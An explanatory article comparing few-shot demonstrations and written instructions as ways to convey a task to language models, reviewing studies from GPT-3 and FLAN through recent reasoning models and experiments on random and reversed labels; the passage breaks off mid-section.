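# Showing versus telling: few-shot examples and written instructions as ways for language models to pass on a skill

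## What does it mean to show a model a task or to describe it?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in response. People can use the prompt to show the model a task, by pasting in a few solved cases followed by a new one, or to describe the task in ordinary language. Many prompts do both. Researchers have compared the two methods since 2020, at first to get better answers. The comparison is now also useful because language models have begun to write prompts for one another.

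A demonstration, or example, is an input given in a prompt with its output, sometimes with the reasoning in between. The output is called the label. An instruction describes what to do without including demonstrations. Prompting is zero-shot with no demonstrations, few-shot with a handful, and many-shot with hundreds or more. Much of this vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In that paper, "few" usually meant 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as GPT-3's prompt could hold.

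Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. When the prompt alone changes the model's behaviour, this is called in-context learning. Some researchers use the term only for learning from demonstrations. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that instructions, explanations and role descriptions also count, since in every case earlier text helps the model predict what comes later.

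An instance is one run of a model with its own prompt. Two instances of the same model share all their weights and differ only in the text each has received.

### One task, set both ways

Suppose that a firm selling kitchen appliances sorts its customers' complaints into "urgent" and "routine". The clerks who do the sorting nearly always agree with one another, but nobody has written down how they decide. The firm now wants a language model to do the job. It could write an instruction:

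> Sort each customer complaint into "urgent" or "routine". Urgent complaints need an answer today, and routine ones can wait.

Or it could paste in four complaints that the clerks have already sorted:

| Complaint | Label |
|---|---|
| The freezer died last night and the food is thawing. | urgent |
| The invoice shows my old address. | routine |
| Sorry to write again, but the washing machine's new hose has not come. | urgent |
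| Disgraceful! A scratch on a brand-new door! | routine |

The instruction leaves out most of what the clerks know. It doesn't specify how to tell which complaints need an answer today, whether a furious customer goes ahead of a calm one, or whether the model should reply with one word or a paragraph of reasons. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) calls this underspecification, meaning that the prompt omits essential requirements and so allows several valid but inconsistent behaviours. Someone with a single question may be content with any of these, but a developer, like the firm here, needs a prompt that works reliably across thousands of cases.

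The four complaints show that the answer should be one word in lower case. They also show part of the clerks' habit that the instruction leaves out. A late hose could probably wait until tomorrow, but this firm gives top priority to customers who have had to write twice. The labels come without reasons, however, so other rules fit all four cases just as well. One is that a complaint is urgent when an appliance is out of action. A silly one is that longer complaints are urgent, since both urgent complaints are longer than both routine ones. If a fifth complaint read "Sorry to write again, but my invoice still shows the old address," the clerks would mark it urgent. A model that had inferred the appliance rule would mark it routine, which is also consistent with the four examples.

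*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 models on ambiguous examples of this kind, in which two features of the input predicted the labels equally well. The models had clear preferences, such as strongly favouring the sentiment of a text over its punctuation. A model's prior is what it expects a task to be before it has seen any examples. Adding an instruction or choosing more meaningful label words often moved the models towards the intended feature, but strong priors were hard to overcome. If a model's prior links urgency to anger, one furious complaint marked "routine" may not be enough to override it.

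The firm can also send the instruction and the examples together. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, trace this format to the task sheets that researchers write for paid online workers, which give a definition of the task, some optional demonstrations, and then the new case.

### How plain descriptions came to work

In 2020 the four labelled complaints would have been the safer choice. GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text. Given the firm's instruction, a base model may well add a third sentence of office policy, because that is a natural continuation. Base models do respond to instructions to some degree, as Lampinen and colleagues note, but demonstrations suit them better because a list of sorted complaints has an obvious next line.

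Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets, with and without demonstrations. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the model answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a full set. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as models got larger, which they took as a sign that larger models might be better at learning from their prompts. They also noted that examples help because format is hard to put into words. Even a person asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know what to put in the table. But GPT-3 did little better than guessing on one hard test of whether one sentence implied another, even with demonstrations.

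Few-shot prompting became the standard way to use such models, and researchers then trained models to respond to descriptions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) further trained a Google base model with 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets, each rewritten as instructions in several wordings. They called the method instruction tuning and the resulting model FLAN. Before testing FLAN on a type of task, such as translation, they excluded every dataset of that type from its training, so it had to work from the description of a kind of task it had not practised.

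Without any demonstrations, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had demonstrations. These counts use the best-performing wording for each dataset and compare two different models, so they do not separate the effect of showing from that of telling. In a more direct test, the researchers repeated the training with the same inputs and outputs but without the instructions. The model did substantially worse on new tasks, which shows that it had needed practice with descriptions in particular. Still, GPT-3 with demonstrations stayed ahead on most of the translation tests, and instruction tuning hurt performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

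OpenAI went further with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team first trained GPT-3 on answers that people had written. People then ranked the model's own answers, and the team built a second model to predict those rankings and trained the first model to score well by that prediction. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 also had a few-shot prompt meant to make it follow instructions better. These ratings were for everyday requests. Of the requests that the team collected, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and only 3.5% asked it to classify something, so the result is weaker evidence about a job like sorting complaints than the percentages suggest.

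A model with this further training is called a post-trained model, and today's chat assistants are all post-trained. Many are also reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Users of earlier models had to ask for that reasoning in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes two ways to do this. The user can give demonstrations that include the reasoning steps, or give only an instruction, which often works without any examples. Results from 2020 about showing and telling are about base models, so they may not hold for a model trained largely to follow descriptions.

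### Split tasks and know-how without words

In the cases so far, a person wrote the prompt, but in factored cognition, a worker who receives a task may have to write prompts for others. Ought, a non-profit research group, developed the idea, and its *Factored Cognition* describes it as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. In its thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes to answer a hard question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. No assistant needs to understand the whole problem. The approach could help with safety because it makes the reasoning explicit. Ought explains that people can then supervise the steps as well as the final result. When language models do the work, each piece goes to a sub-worker, an instance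 that sees little else. Commercial systems already delegate this way. In Anthropic's developer tools, for example, the main agent can pass a subagent only the text of a request, unless the subagent starts as a copy of the whole conversation.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that someone can use but cannot fully state, such as how to catch a ball or tie a knot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, who set out the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). *Tacit Knowledge*, a background paper from the London School of Economics, describes what he thought followed for teaching. People cannot pass on an art by prescription if nobody can specify it in detail. The apprentice has to watch and imitate the master, and in doing so picks up rules that the master does not consciously know. Such an art disappears if a whole generation stops practising it.

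Polanyi left it unclear whether he meant only that people can follow such rules without stating them, or that nobody could ever state them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1968 that even when a person doesn't know how she does a thing, there must still be an answer to how it is done. If Fodor is right, a patient enough observer could write down the clerks' habit even though the clerks cannot. Some recent evidence supports this. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI model real maths-tutoring conversations and had it write out the steps behind the expert tutors' replies. Novices who trained with the model's write-up came closer to the experts' scores than novices who trained with steps drawn from interviews with expert tutors. Both groups also saw the same three example conversations. Whether a skill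 is tacit may therefore depend on who is trying to put it into words.

An apprentice can work beside a master for years, but a sub-worker has only its weights and the message it receives. If the sender has know-how it cannot state, it can pass that on only through examples. *Intuition*, a forum post, argues that such know-how is a serious problem for factored cognition as a whole, because people cannot see most of their own mental steps and so cannot split them up. The post quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah on the mathematician Ramanujan, who could answer a very hard problem at once but explain only that he had asked himself what the answer should be. According to the post, people usually develop such abilities by working through many problems over a career. A prompt full of examples is the closest a sub-worker can get to that experience, and it may be a poor substitute.

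### Scores, contents and abilities

Discussions of showing and telling often conflate three questions: which prompt scores higher, what the prompt conveys, and whether any ability has been passed on. The first is the easiest to answer. To choose a prompt, the firm only needs to give the instruction to one instance and the four complaints to another, have both sort a few hundred new complaints, and count how often each one's answers match the clerks'.

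If the examples work better than the instructions, that result does not explain why. The model may have picked up the rule about customers who write twice, learned only the one-word format, or copied the label of the most similar complaint. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test in which copying a nearby demonstration leads to one answer and combining information from across the prompt leads to another. Of 17 models, about a third leaned towards the copied answer, a few showed no clear leaning, and the rest leaned towards the answer that fitted the rule. The researchers also followed models through training and found that the models began to favour the relevant parts of the prompt long before their accuracy rose above chance, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change. Conversely, models sometimes answer accurately even when the examples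 have random labels.

It is harder to tell whether a model has gained a new ability. Brown and colleagues said they could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its demonstrations or only recognised tasks from its training. Later writers distinguish task recognition, in which the prompt identifies something the model can already do, from task learning, in which the model learns a new link between inputs and outputs. Brown and colleagues expected tasks to fall on a spectrum between the two. They reasoned that GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but seemed more likely to have learned to unscramble words from the demonstrations. *Agentic Large Language Models* leans towards recognition, and describes examples as activating the relevant part of a model's existing knowledge.

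Both could happen in the complaint task. A current model can rank thawing food as more urgent than a wrong address without the firm's help. The rule about customers who write twice is more likely to have been learned from the examples, but other firms have the same custom, so the examples may only have pointed the model to something in its training text. Two instances of the same model share the same weights, so the only know-how the sender can pass on is what it has picked up from its own prompt, for example from a morning's worth of the clerks' decisions.

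## Which works better when both are tried on the same task?

The answer has changed as models have improved. In a large comparison from 2024, a few well-chosen examples raised scores more than a carefully tuned instruction did, but many newer models do as well or better on maths problems without examples. Examples still help on some tasks where the right answer depends on a convention, such as where "positive" ends and "strongly positive" begins. The results also depend on how much work the researchers put into each method and how they marked the answers.

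### Pricing a prompt in training cases

In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) made an early attempt to measure how much a written description is worth. They trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model with 355 million weights, on the same classification tasks in two ways. One version was given only the text, and a newly added output layer learned to choose a class. The other was given the text inside a written prompt with a gap, and learned to fill the gap with a word such as "yes" or "no".

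The researchers trained each version on increasing amounts of labelled data, from 10 cases up to the full dataset. They then measured how many more cases the version without a prompt needed to match the other's accuracy, averaged over the range of accuracies that both reached. The prompt saved about 3,500 training cases on MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the version with the prompt needed 424 more cases than the version without it.

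Some of this benefit depended little on what the answer words meant. When Le Scao and Rush replaced them with random first names, so that a name stood for "yes", the prompt still helped as much as about 3,350 additional training examples on MNLI. Meaning mattered more on smaller datasets. The wording of the prompt usually affected results less than chance variation between training runs.

These figures apply to training rather than to prompting, so the appliance firm can't use them to work out how many sorted complaints it would have to paste into a prompt to match a good instruction. They do suggest that the number of examples needed to match an instruction varies by task.

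### Tuned instructions against chosen examples

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, compared the two inside the prompt itself. They write a prompt as

P(x) = [I, e₁, …, eₖ, x]

where I is the instruction, e₁ to eₖ are the examples and x is the new case. Tuning a prompt means searching for the I, or the set of examples, that gives the highest average score on a validation set, which is a set of labelled cases reserved for this purpose. The researchers then measured the winning prompt on different cases.

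They used more than 20 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, arithmetic and questions about word order. A fifth of the cases went to tuning and the rest to testing. The main model was Google's PaLM 2. Every search for an instruction began with "Let's think step by step," and a larger model wrote the revisions. The team tried four methods:

- **APE** keeps the instructions that score best, has the larger model paraphrase them, and repeats.
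- **ProTeGi** collects cases that the smaller model got wrong. The larger model explains what was wrong with the instruction and rewrites it.
- **PromptAgent** works in a similar way but uses a more elaborate search to plan its revisions.
- **OPRO** gives the larger model a list of earlier instructions with their scores and asks for a better one.

The examples took no extra work to produce, because whenever PaLM 2 solved a validation case correctly, the team could reuse the question with the model's own reasoning and answer. Most prompts contained three such examples. The simplest way to choose them was at random. The team also tried picking the cases most similar to the new one, or a varied set, but neither method was reliably better than random selection.

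Searching for a good set of examples worked better. In random search, the team tried 32 random sets of three examples and kept the set with the highest validation score. In mutation, they started with eight sets, then repeatedly swapped single examples in and out of the best one. This also took 32 evaluations, each scoring one candidate prompt on the validation set. Each instruction method was allowed the same number.

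The table gives PaLM 2's average accuracy on the test cases, in per cent.

| Instruction | No examples | Random examples | Random search | Mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.30 | 66.91 | 71.16 | 72.92 |
| APE | 64.96 | 69.11 | 75.88 | 76.25 |
| ProTeGi | 68.13 | 70.81 | 75.90 | 77.29 |
| PromptAgent | 65.66 | 67.65 | 72.51 | 72.77 |
| OPRO | 63.04 | 68.50 | 73.02 | 73.06 |

Using 32 evaluations to choose the examples worked better than using them to tune the instruction. The untuned instruction with the best examples scored 72.92%, while the best tuned instruction with random examples scored 70.81%. Doing both gave the highest score, 77.29%, but took twice as many evaluations. When the team divided 32 evaluations between the two, every split they tried scored higher than using all 32 on either one.

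The lead was smaller on a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, where the untuned instruction with examples from random search scored 83.25% and ProTeGi with random examples scored 82.40%. More examples did not necessarily help. Filling the prompt with every validation case that Gemini had solved scored 80.43%, lower than using three well-chosen examples.

The best examples suggest why they worked. In one task, each person in a chain says whether the previous person is lying, and the model must decide whether the last one tells the truth. The best examples worked through the chain in short, regular steps, which the model imitated, and accuracy rose from 55% to 97%. On a sarcasm task where step-by-step reasoning is known not to help, the best examples gave only the answer. The model also answered directly, even though its instruction was to reason step by step, and accuracy rose from 73% to 87%.

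Wan and colleagues also found that tuned instructions often contained examples. For a task about the order of adjectives, ProTeGi produced a long instruction that scored 84.5%. It listed rules and a mnemonic, but the larger model had also copied in several of the failed cases it was meant to generalise from, with their correct answers. These cases alone scored 80.5%, while the rules without them scored 71.0%. Some of the performance that the table lists under instructions is therefore due to examples.

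### How even was the contest?

In some ways the instructions had more help than the examples, because a larger model wrote them and the count of 32 evaluations leaves out that work. But the first row of the table compares examples to almost no instruction, since "Let's think step by step" doesn't describe any task. None of the rows has an instruction written by a person who knew the task well. The firm's clerks might write better instructions than ProTeGi, if they could explain their habits at all.

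The examples were also the model's own correct solutions, in its own style, so the result may not hold for labels alone or for solutions copied from a textbook. The firm could make such examples by having the model sort old complaints and keeping the answers that match the clerks' labels.

Another result from the same experiments suggests that much of the benefit came from getting PaLM 2 to reason at all. The researchers tried starting APE from instructions that a model had written after seeing solved cases. These may have described the tasks better, but they averaged 56.7%, below the 60.3% for "Let's think step by step." PaLM 2 tended to answer straight away when given the fuller descriptions, whereas a reasoning model would have worked through the problem under either instruction.

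Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave each method the same 100, 200 or 300 labelled cases from six datasets. One method put all the cases in the prompt, another included only the five most similar to each new question, and a third used the cases only to find mistakes and revise the instruction. The plain instruction averaged 74.50%. The best averages were 77.83% with all the cases in the prompt, 78.33% with the five most similar, and 74.25% with a revised instruction.

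Examples scored higher again, but by only three or four points. This time GPT-4o-mini revised its own instructions, in at most three rounds, which may explain why revision didn't help. The biggest gain was on a maths dataset, from 54.5% to 66.0%, where the model had to give an answer with no working. On BoolQ, the plain instruction scored highest.

Krazius and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, but they tested only the best setting on each dataset against the runner-up. On one dataset, they compared 300 examples with 100 and 200. The tests therefore can't show whether examples generally work better than instructions.

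### Worked solutions and stronger models

A maths example usually includes a worked solution. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether such solutions still help newer models. They tested Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and other open models on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

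On GSM8K, the prompt with no examples did best once the researchers corrected the standard marking program to read the boxed answer. The original program took the last number in the response, which was sometimes not the boxed one. Examples had seemed to help because models that had seen them were more likely to put their answer last. The researchers then tried several published ways of choosing eight examples, and nearly all of them did no better than the instruction alone. The rare gains were about 0.2 points, small enough to be chance.

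Cheng and colleagues also replaced the usual solutions in the examples with ones written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The new examples worked better than the ordinary ones, but seldom better than a prompt with no examples. Examples did help some weaker or older models, including Llama 2, even after the marking was fixed. The team suggests that these models need to see intermediate steps that newer models have already learned in training.

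They also damaged the examples by shuffling the words or replacing half of the text with "XXX". Accuracy barely changed in most settings, and they concluded that strong models largely ignore worked examples. But in one of their own checks, Llama 3.1 8B made almost exactly as many mistakes with eight examples as with none, and only about half of them were on the same problems. So the examples did affect the model's answers, without raising its score.

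*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that examples can appear to improve a model's maths when they have only taught it the expected answer format. Given one worked example from GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's own answer marker. The same solutions scored 86.9% when the researchers had the model restate its final answer as a plain number. With 16 examples, the two scores were 81.1% and 84.5%. The first method therefore showed a large improvement from the extra examples, although the model's maths had become slightly worse.

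They also compared the dataset's solutions with the model's own as examples. Mathstral, a model trained for maths, scored 83.8% with no examples and at most 74.2% with the dataset's solutions. With its own correct solutions, it scored up to 83.6%, no better than with no examples. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from making the model imitate somebody else's style.

Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model that sometimes gave an answer before working it out, gained much more. Its score rose from 67.3% with no guidance to about 80% with several solved problems from the dataset as examples, and to 81.4% with the instruction "Let's think step by step" and no examples. All three models date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion weights, so these results don't cover the strongest current systems.

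### Do reasoning models need examples?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in the list of limitations in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". They advise users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without examples. They give no figures alongside this advice, but other researchers soon tested it.

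Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether the problem was that most examples came from weaker models. For each new question, they used R1's long solutions to the most similar questions as examples. They tested five reasoning models with up to 32 billion weights. Two of these had been trained on R1's solutions, so the examples matched the style of their training data. Accuracy still fell in every case. On AIME 2025, a high-school maths competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by as much as 35. The losses were smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

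The researchers found that the models tended to treat a similar problem as the same problem, and often missed the part of the method that would have been useful. One new problem was to choose chairs so that nobody sat between two other people. The example had listed pairs of neighbours, which would have worked here too, but the model ruled out any two people sitting next to each other, which is a stricter condition.

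Wang and colleagues then had the model turn the example into advice. The model compared the two problems, wrote down which techniques applied to the new one, and then solved it without seeing the example. On AIME, this raised the score of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, from 34% to 48%. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points. The method takes several steps per question, but it also beat other ways of using extra computation. For these problems, a worked solution was more useful after the model had turned it into an instruction.

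However, DeepSeek's advice does not hold for every kind of task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, Huang and Wang (2025) had R1 sort product reviews into five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive. It scored 76.8% with no examples and 91.3% with 30. The prompt named the classes but didn't explain the boundaries between them, which the people who labelled the reviews had to decide. R1 can't work out that sort of convention by thinking harder, as it can the answer to a maths problem, and the same is true of the firm's rule about customers who write twice.

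The exact size of the gain is uncertain. R1's score dropped to 86.6% with 40 examples and 82.6% with 50. The researchers used one random set of examples for each number, so the peak at 30 may be partly due to luck. Still, R1 did better with examples than without at every number they tried.

### From a handful to hundreds

As models could take longer prompts, researchers went from a few examples to hundreds and then thousands. Some put an entire dataset into the prompt, according to *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025). Most of the early successes were on classification.

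Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested whether adding examples also helps with problems that need reasoning. On classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, models without built-in reasoning improved steadily with more examples. When the same models received more worked maths solutions, their scores were unstable and often fell. Reasoning models mostly benefited. Qwen3-14B's score on geometry problems, for instance, rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128.

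This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but the two teams chose their examples differently. Wang and colleagues used the problems they could find that were most similar to the one being solved. Chung and colleagues found that similar examples helped with the bank questions, but on maths they did worse than an ordinary selection and even worse than the least similar examples. Two geometry problems can share most of their wording but need different methods. Chung and colleagues also never tested fewer than 16 examples, so their experiments show that 128 examples can be better than 16, but not that either is better than none.

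Reasoning models did not always improve with more examples either. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 76.0% on geometry with 16 examples and 75.8% with 128, although it gained about five points on questions about detective stories. Qwen3-14B lost about three points on the detective-story questions.

To test whether the models were learning methods from the solutions, Chung and colleagues kept every question and final answer but replaced all the reasoning with the solution to the first problem. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, Qwen3-14B scored 70.6% instead of 73.1%, and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% instead of 67.0%. The researchers reasonably take the drop as evidence that the models absorb procedures, but most of Qwen3-8B's improvement must have come from something else in the prompt. Increasing the number of examples from 16 to 128 raised its score by 9.4 points with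 the right reasoning and by 8.1 points with the wrong reasoning.

As in the earlier experiments, the models' own solutions made better examples than the dataset's. Given 128 number theory examples, Qwen3-14B averaged 94.4% with its own solutions and 91.2% with the dataset's. The order of the examples also mattered, and its effect on maths grew with the number of examples. Arranging them so that each led smoothly to the next raised GPT-5.2's geometry score by up to 5.4 points. A user who pastes in 64 solutions in an arbitrary order may therefore underestimate how much they can help.

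### Tests on recent models

Adding a few examples now makes little difference to strong models on many familiar tasks. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's scores on text classification by 1 to 3%. The gains were closer to 4% on more subjective tasks, including one on sarcasm. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, but its score fell on one set of questions.

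A few examples may also be too few to convey a skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 had to predict which of two research ideas would do better. Three examples changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point, whether it was set to reason a little or a lot. At the highest reasoning setting, it scored 61.1% without examples and 60.4% with them. Much smaller models did better after training on thousands of labelled pairs, so past cases did contain something useful that three examples failed to convey.

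Current models can still gain a lot from examples that contain information they can't get elsewhere. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to navigate made-up networks of fruit names and name the fruit two steps to the right. The researchers switched the models' reasoning off or set it low. With 32 examples, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right, and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus also improved substantially. But the instruction told the models only to complete the pattern and choose from a list of fruits. It didn't mention moving two steps to the right, so the test doesn't show whether one sentence stating that rule would have worked just as well.

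## Do the labels in the examples have to be correct?

Often they don't, as long as the model already knows how to do the task. In 2022, researchers put random labels on the examples in a prompt and found that scores barely fell. The examples seemed to show the model what kind of task it had and what an answer should look like, but not how to get the answer right. Wrong labels did much more harm in later experiments, which used larger models and tasks whose rule the model could find only in the prompt.

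### The random-label experiment

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) to GPT-3 (175 billion). They count these as 12 models because they used each in two ways. In the direct method, they give the model the new case and check which label it rates as the most likely continuation. In the channel method, they give it each possible label in turn and check which one makes the text of the new case most likely.

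The tests covered 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, on subjects such as sentiment, hate speech and school science. To save money, the team ran GPT-3 and one other large model on only six of them. The team compared a prompt with no examples, a prompt with 16 correctly labelled examples, and a prompt with the same 16 examples but with labels drawn at random from the possible answers.

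Models usually did clearly better with correctly labelled examples than with none. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The gap stayed small with fewer or more examples, and scores hardly rose beyond eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random.

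Random labels are sometimes right, and in a task with two labels, about half of them will be. The team therefore tried prompts in which every label was wrong, on nine of the datasets. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training on tasks set out as examples, kept 92% of the benefit of examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification. It still did better with 16 wrongly labeled examples than with none.

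### The four parts of an example

To find out what was helping, Min and colleagues divided an example into four parts: the pairing of each input with its label, the source of the inputs, the set of labels, and the format in which a label follows each input. They then removed these parts from the prompt. Applied to the appliance firm's complaint about the freezer, their versions would look like this:

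| Version | Input | Label | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The freezer died last night and the food is thawing. | urgent | nothing |
| Random label | The freezer died last night and the food is thawing. | routine | pairing |
| Unrelated text | The council will vote on the new bridge in May. | routine | pairing, source of the inputs |
| Random word | The freezer died last night and the food is thawing. | wave | pairing, set of labels |
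| Input only | The freezer died last night and the food is thawing. | | pairing, set of labels, format |
| Label only | | urgent | pairing, source of the inputs, format |

The source of the inputs mattered more than the pairing, which had only the small effect described above. When the researchers replaced the inputs with sentences from news articles, scores fell by a further 3 to 16 points for GPT-J in both methods and for MetaICL in the channel method. They suggest that a model predicts better after text of the same kind because it made its predictions after such text during training.

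Using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points in the direct method, where the model has to produce a label and the examples no longer show which labels are available. The drop was at most 2 points in the channel method, because there the model never has to produce a label.

The format of the examples mattered too. Prompts with only inputs or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples, and sometimes worse. But much of the content could be replaced as long as each example still paired an input with a label. With the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of the benefit of examples in classification when the inputs were random news sentences and the labels were chosen at random from the right set.

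Min and colleagues concluded that the models were not learning new tasks from their prompts in the strict sense of picking up the link between inputs and labels. The models must have learned that link in training, for instance by seeing the word "positive" near favourable reviews. In a looser sense, they did learn from the prompts, because the examples helped them adapt to the kind of text and the available answers.

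The experiment was limited to classification and multiple choice, because it is hard to write a wrong answer to an open-ended question that still looks like a typical answer. The tasks were also familiar, and the researchers expected random labels to fail on tasks that training had not already covered. Some losses were much larger than the average, including one of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on financial news.

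The model may also be familiar with the test questions themselves. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that examples bring out text that a model memorised in training, and that most of this effect remains when the examples have no labels. When examples helped, accuracy and memorisation rose together. This is only a correlation, but when a model stays accurate on a well-known dataset despite random labels, some of that accuracy may come from recall.

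### How much the set-up matters

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, suspected that averages over many datasets had hidden the importance of labels. They took 17 classification datasets, varied the share of correct labels, and fitted a straight line to the results:

y = β₀ + β₁s

Here y is the model's accuracy, s is the percentage of examples with correct labels, and β₀ is the predicted accuracy when every label is wrong. The slope β₁, which they call sensitivity, averaged 0.309 in their set-up, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for every extra percentage point of wrong labels. At that rate, making half the labels wrong would lower accuracy by about 15 points, and making all of them wrong would lower it by about 31.

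Results again varied widely around the average. Sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero, where wrong labels helped a little, to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset. Where it was below 0.1, the models could usually hardly do the task. A model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, so a small drop is poor evidence that labels don't matter.

Yoo and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of examples depends on correct labels:

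GLER = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no examples)

GLER stands for ground-truth label effect ratio. Suppose a model scores 50% with no examples, 65% with randomly labeled examples and 70% with correctly labeled ones. Having the right labels accounts for 5 of the 20 points gained, so the ratio is 0.25.

The channel method made models less sensitive to wrong labels than the direct method did, and correcting for a model's general preference for certain label words also reduced sensitivity. More examples made models more sensitive. A more detailed task description made them less sensitive without lowering their accuracy, so a good instruction can partly make up for wrongly labeled examples.

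Some of the harm may come from changing how often each label appears. If most examples in a dataset are "not hateful", making the labels wrong also makes "hateful" the most common label, and models tend to favour frequent labels. When the researchers repeated the test on unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt, sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for another.

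Researchers usually pick examples at random, and a random science question seldom involves the reasoning that the next one needs. A question about what helps people cook, for instance, may be easier to answer after other questions about what an object generates. In *Can In-context Learners Learn a Reasoning Concept from Demonstrations?*, Štefánik and Kadlčík (2022) instead chose examples that shared a fact, relation or logical pattern with the new question. Each kind of shared reasoning helped at least one model, but most models did not benefit consistently, and larger models were no better at using it. Models of that period therefore often failed to use the content of their examples even when it was relevant.

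### Reversed and meaningless labels

Reversing every label gives a clearer test than assigning labels at random. A model that follows the examples will then score below chance, while one that relies on what it already knows will score as it did with correct labels.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels in the examples for five families of models from OpenAI and Google, using 16 examples for each label. Small models barely changed their answers, while the largest changed many of them. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, for example, scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with reversed ones. Reversing every answer would have given a score of 9.7%, so the model still sometimes used the labels' usual meaning. GPT-3's score fell only to about chance. Since GPT-3 was the largest model in Min and colleagues' experiment,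 the two studies are compatible.

The team also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar" but used them consistently, so that every positive review might be labelled "bar". Models could learn this pattern from the examples, whereas Min and colleagues had matched random words to inputs without any pattern. Large models lost little accuracy compared with ordinary labels, while small models lost much more. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored around chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights but well above it with 540 billion.

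Training models to follow instructions helped them learn arbitrary labels but made them worse at following reversed ones. After this training, the smallest PaLM model did 9.6 points better with "foo" and "bar" as labels. When every label in the examples was reversed, the original PaLM models scored as low as 31% against the correct labels, which shows that they were following the reversed ones. The tuned models never fell below chance. A post-trained model may therefore learn a new label more easily than a new meaning for a familiar one.

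Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used similar tests to separate task recognition from task learning. If a model only recognises the task, it shouldn't matter which label goes with which input:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

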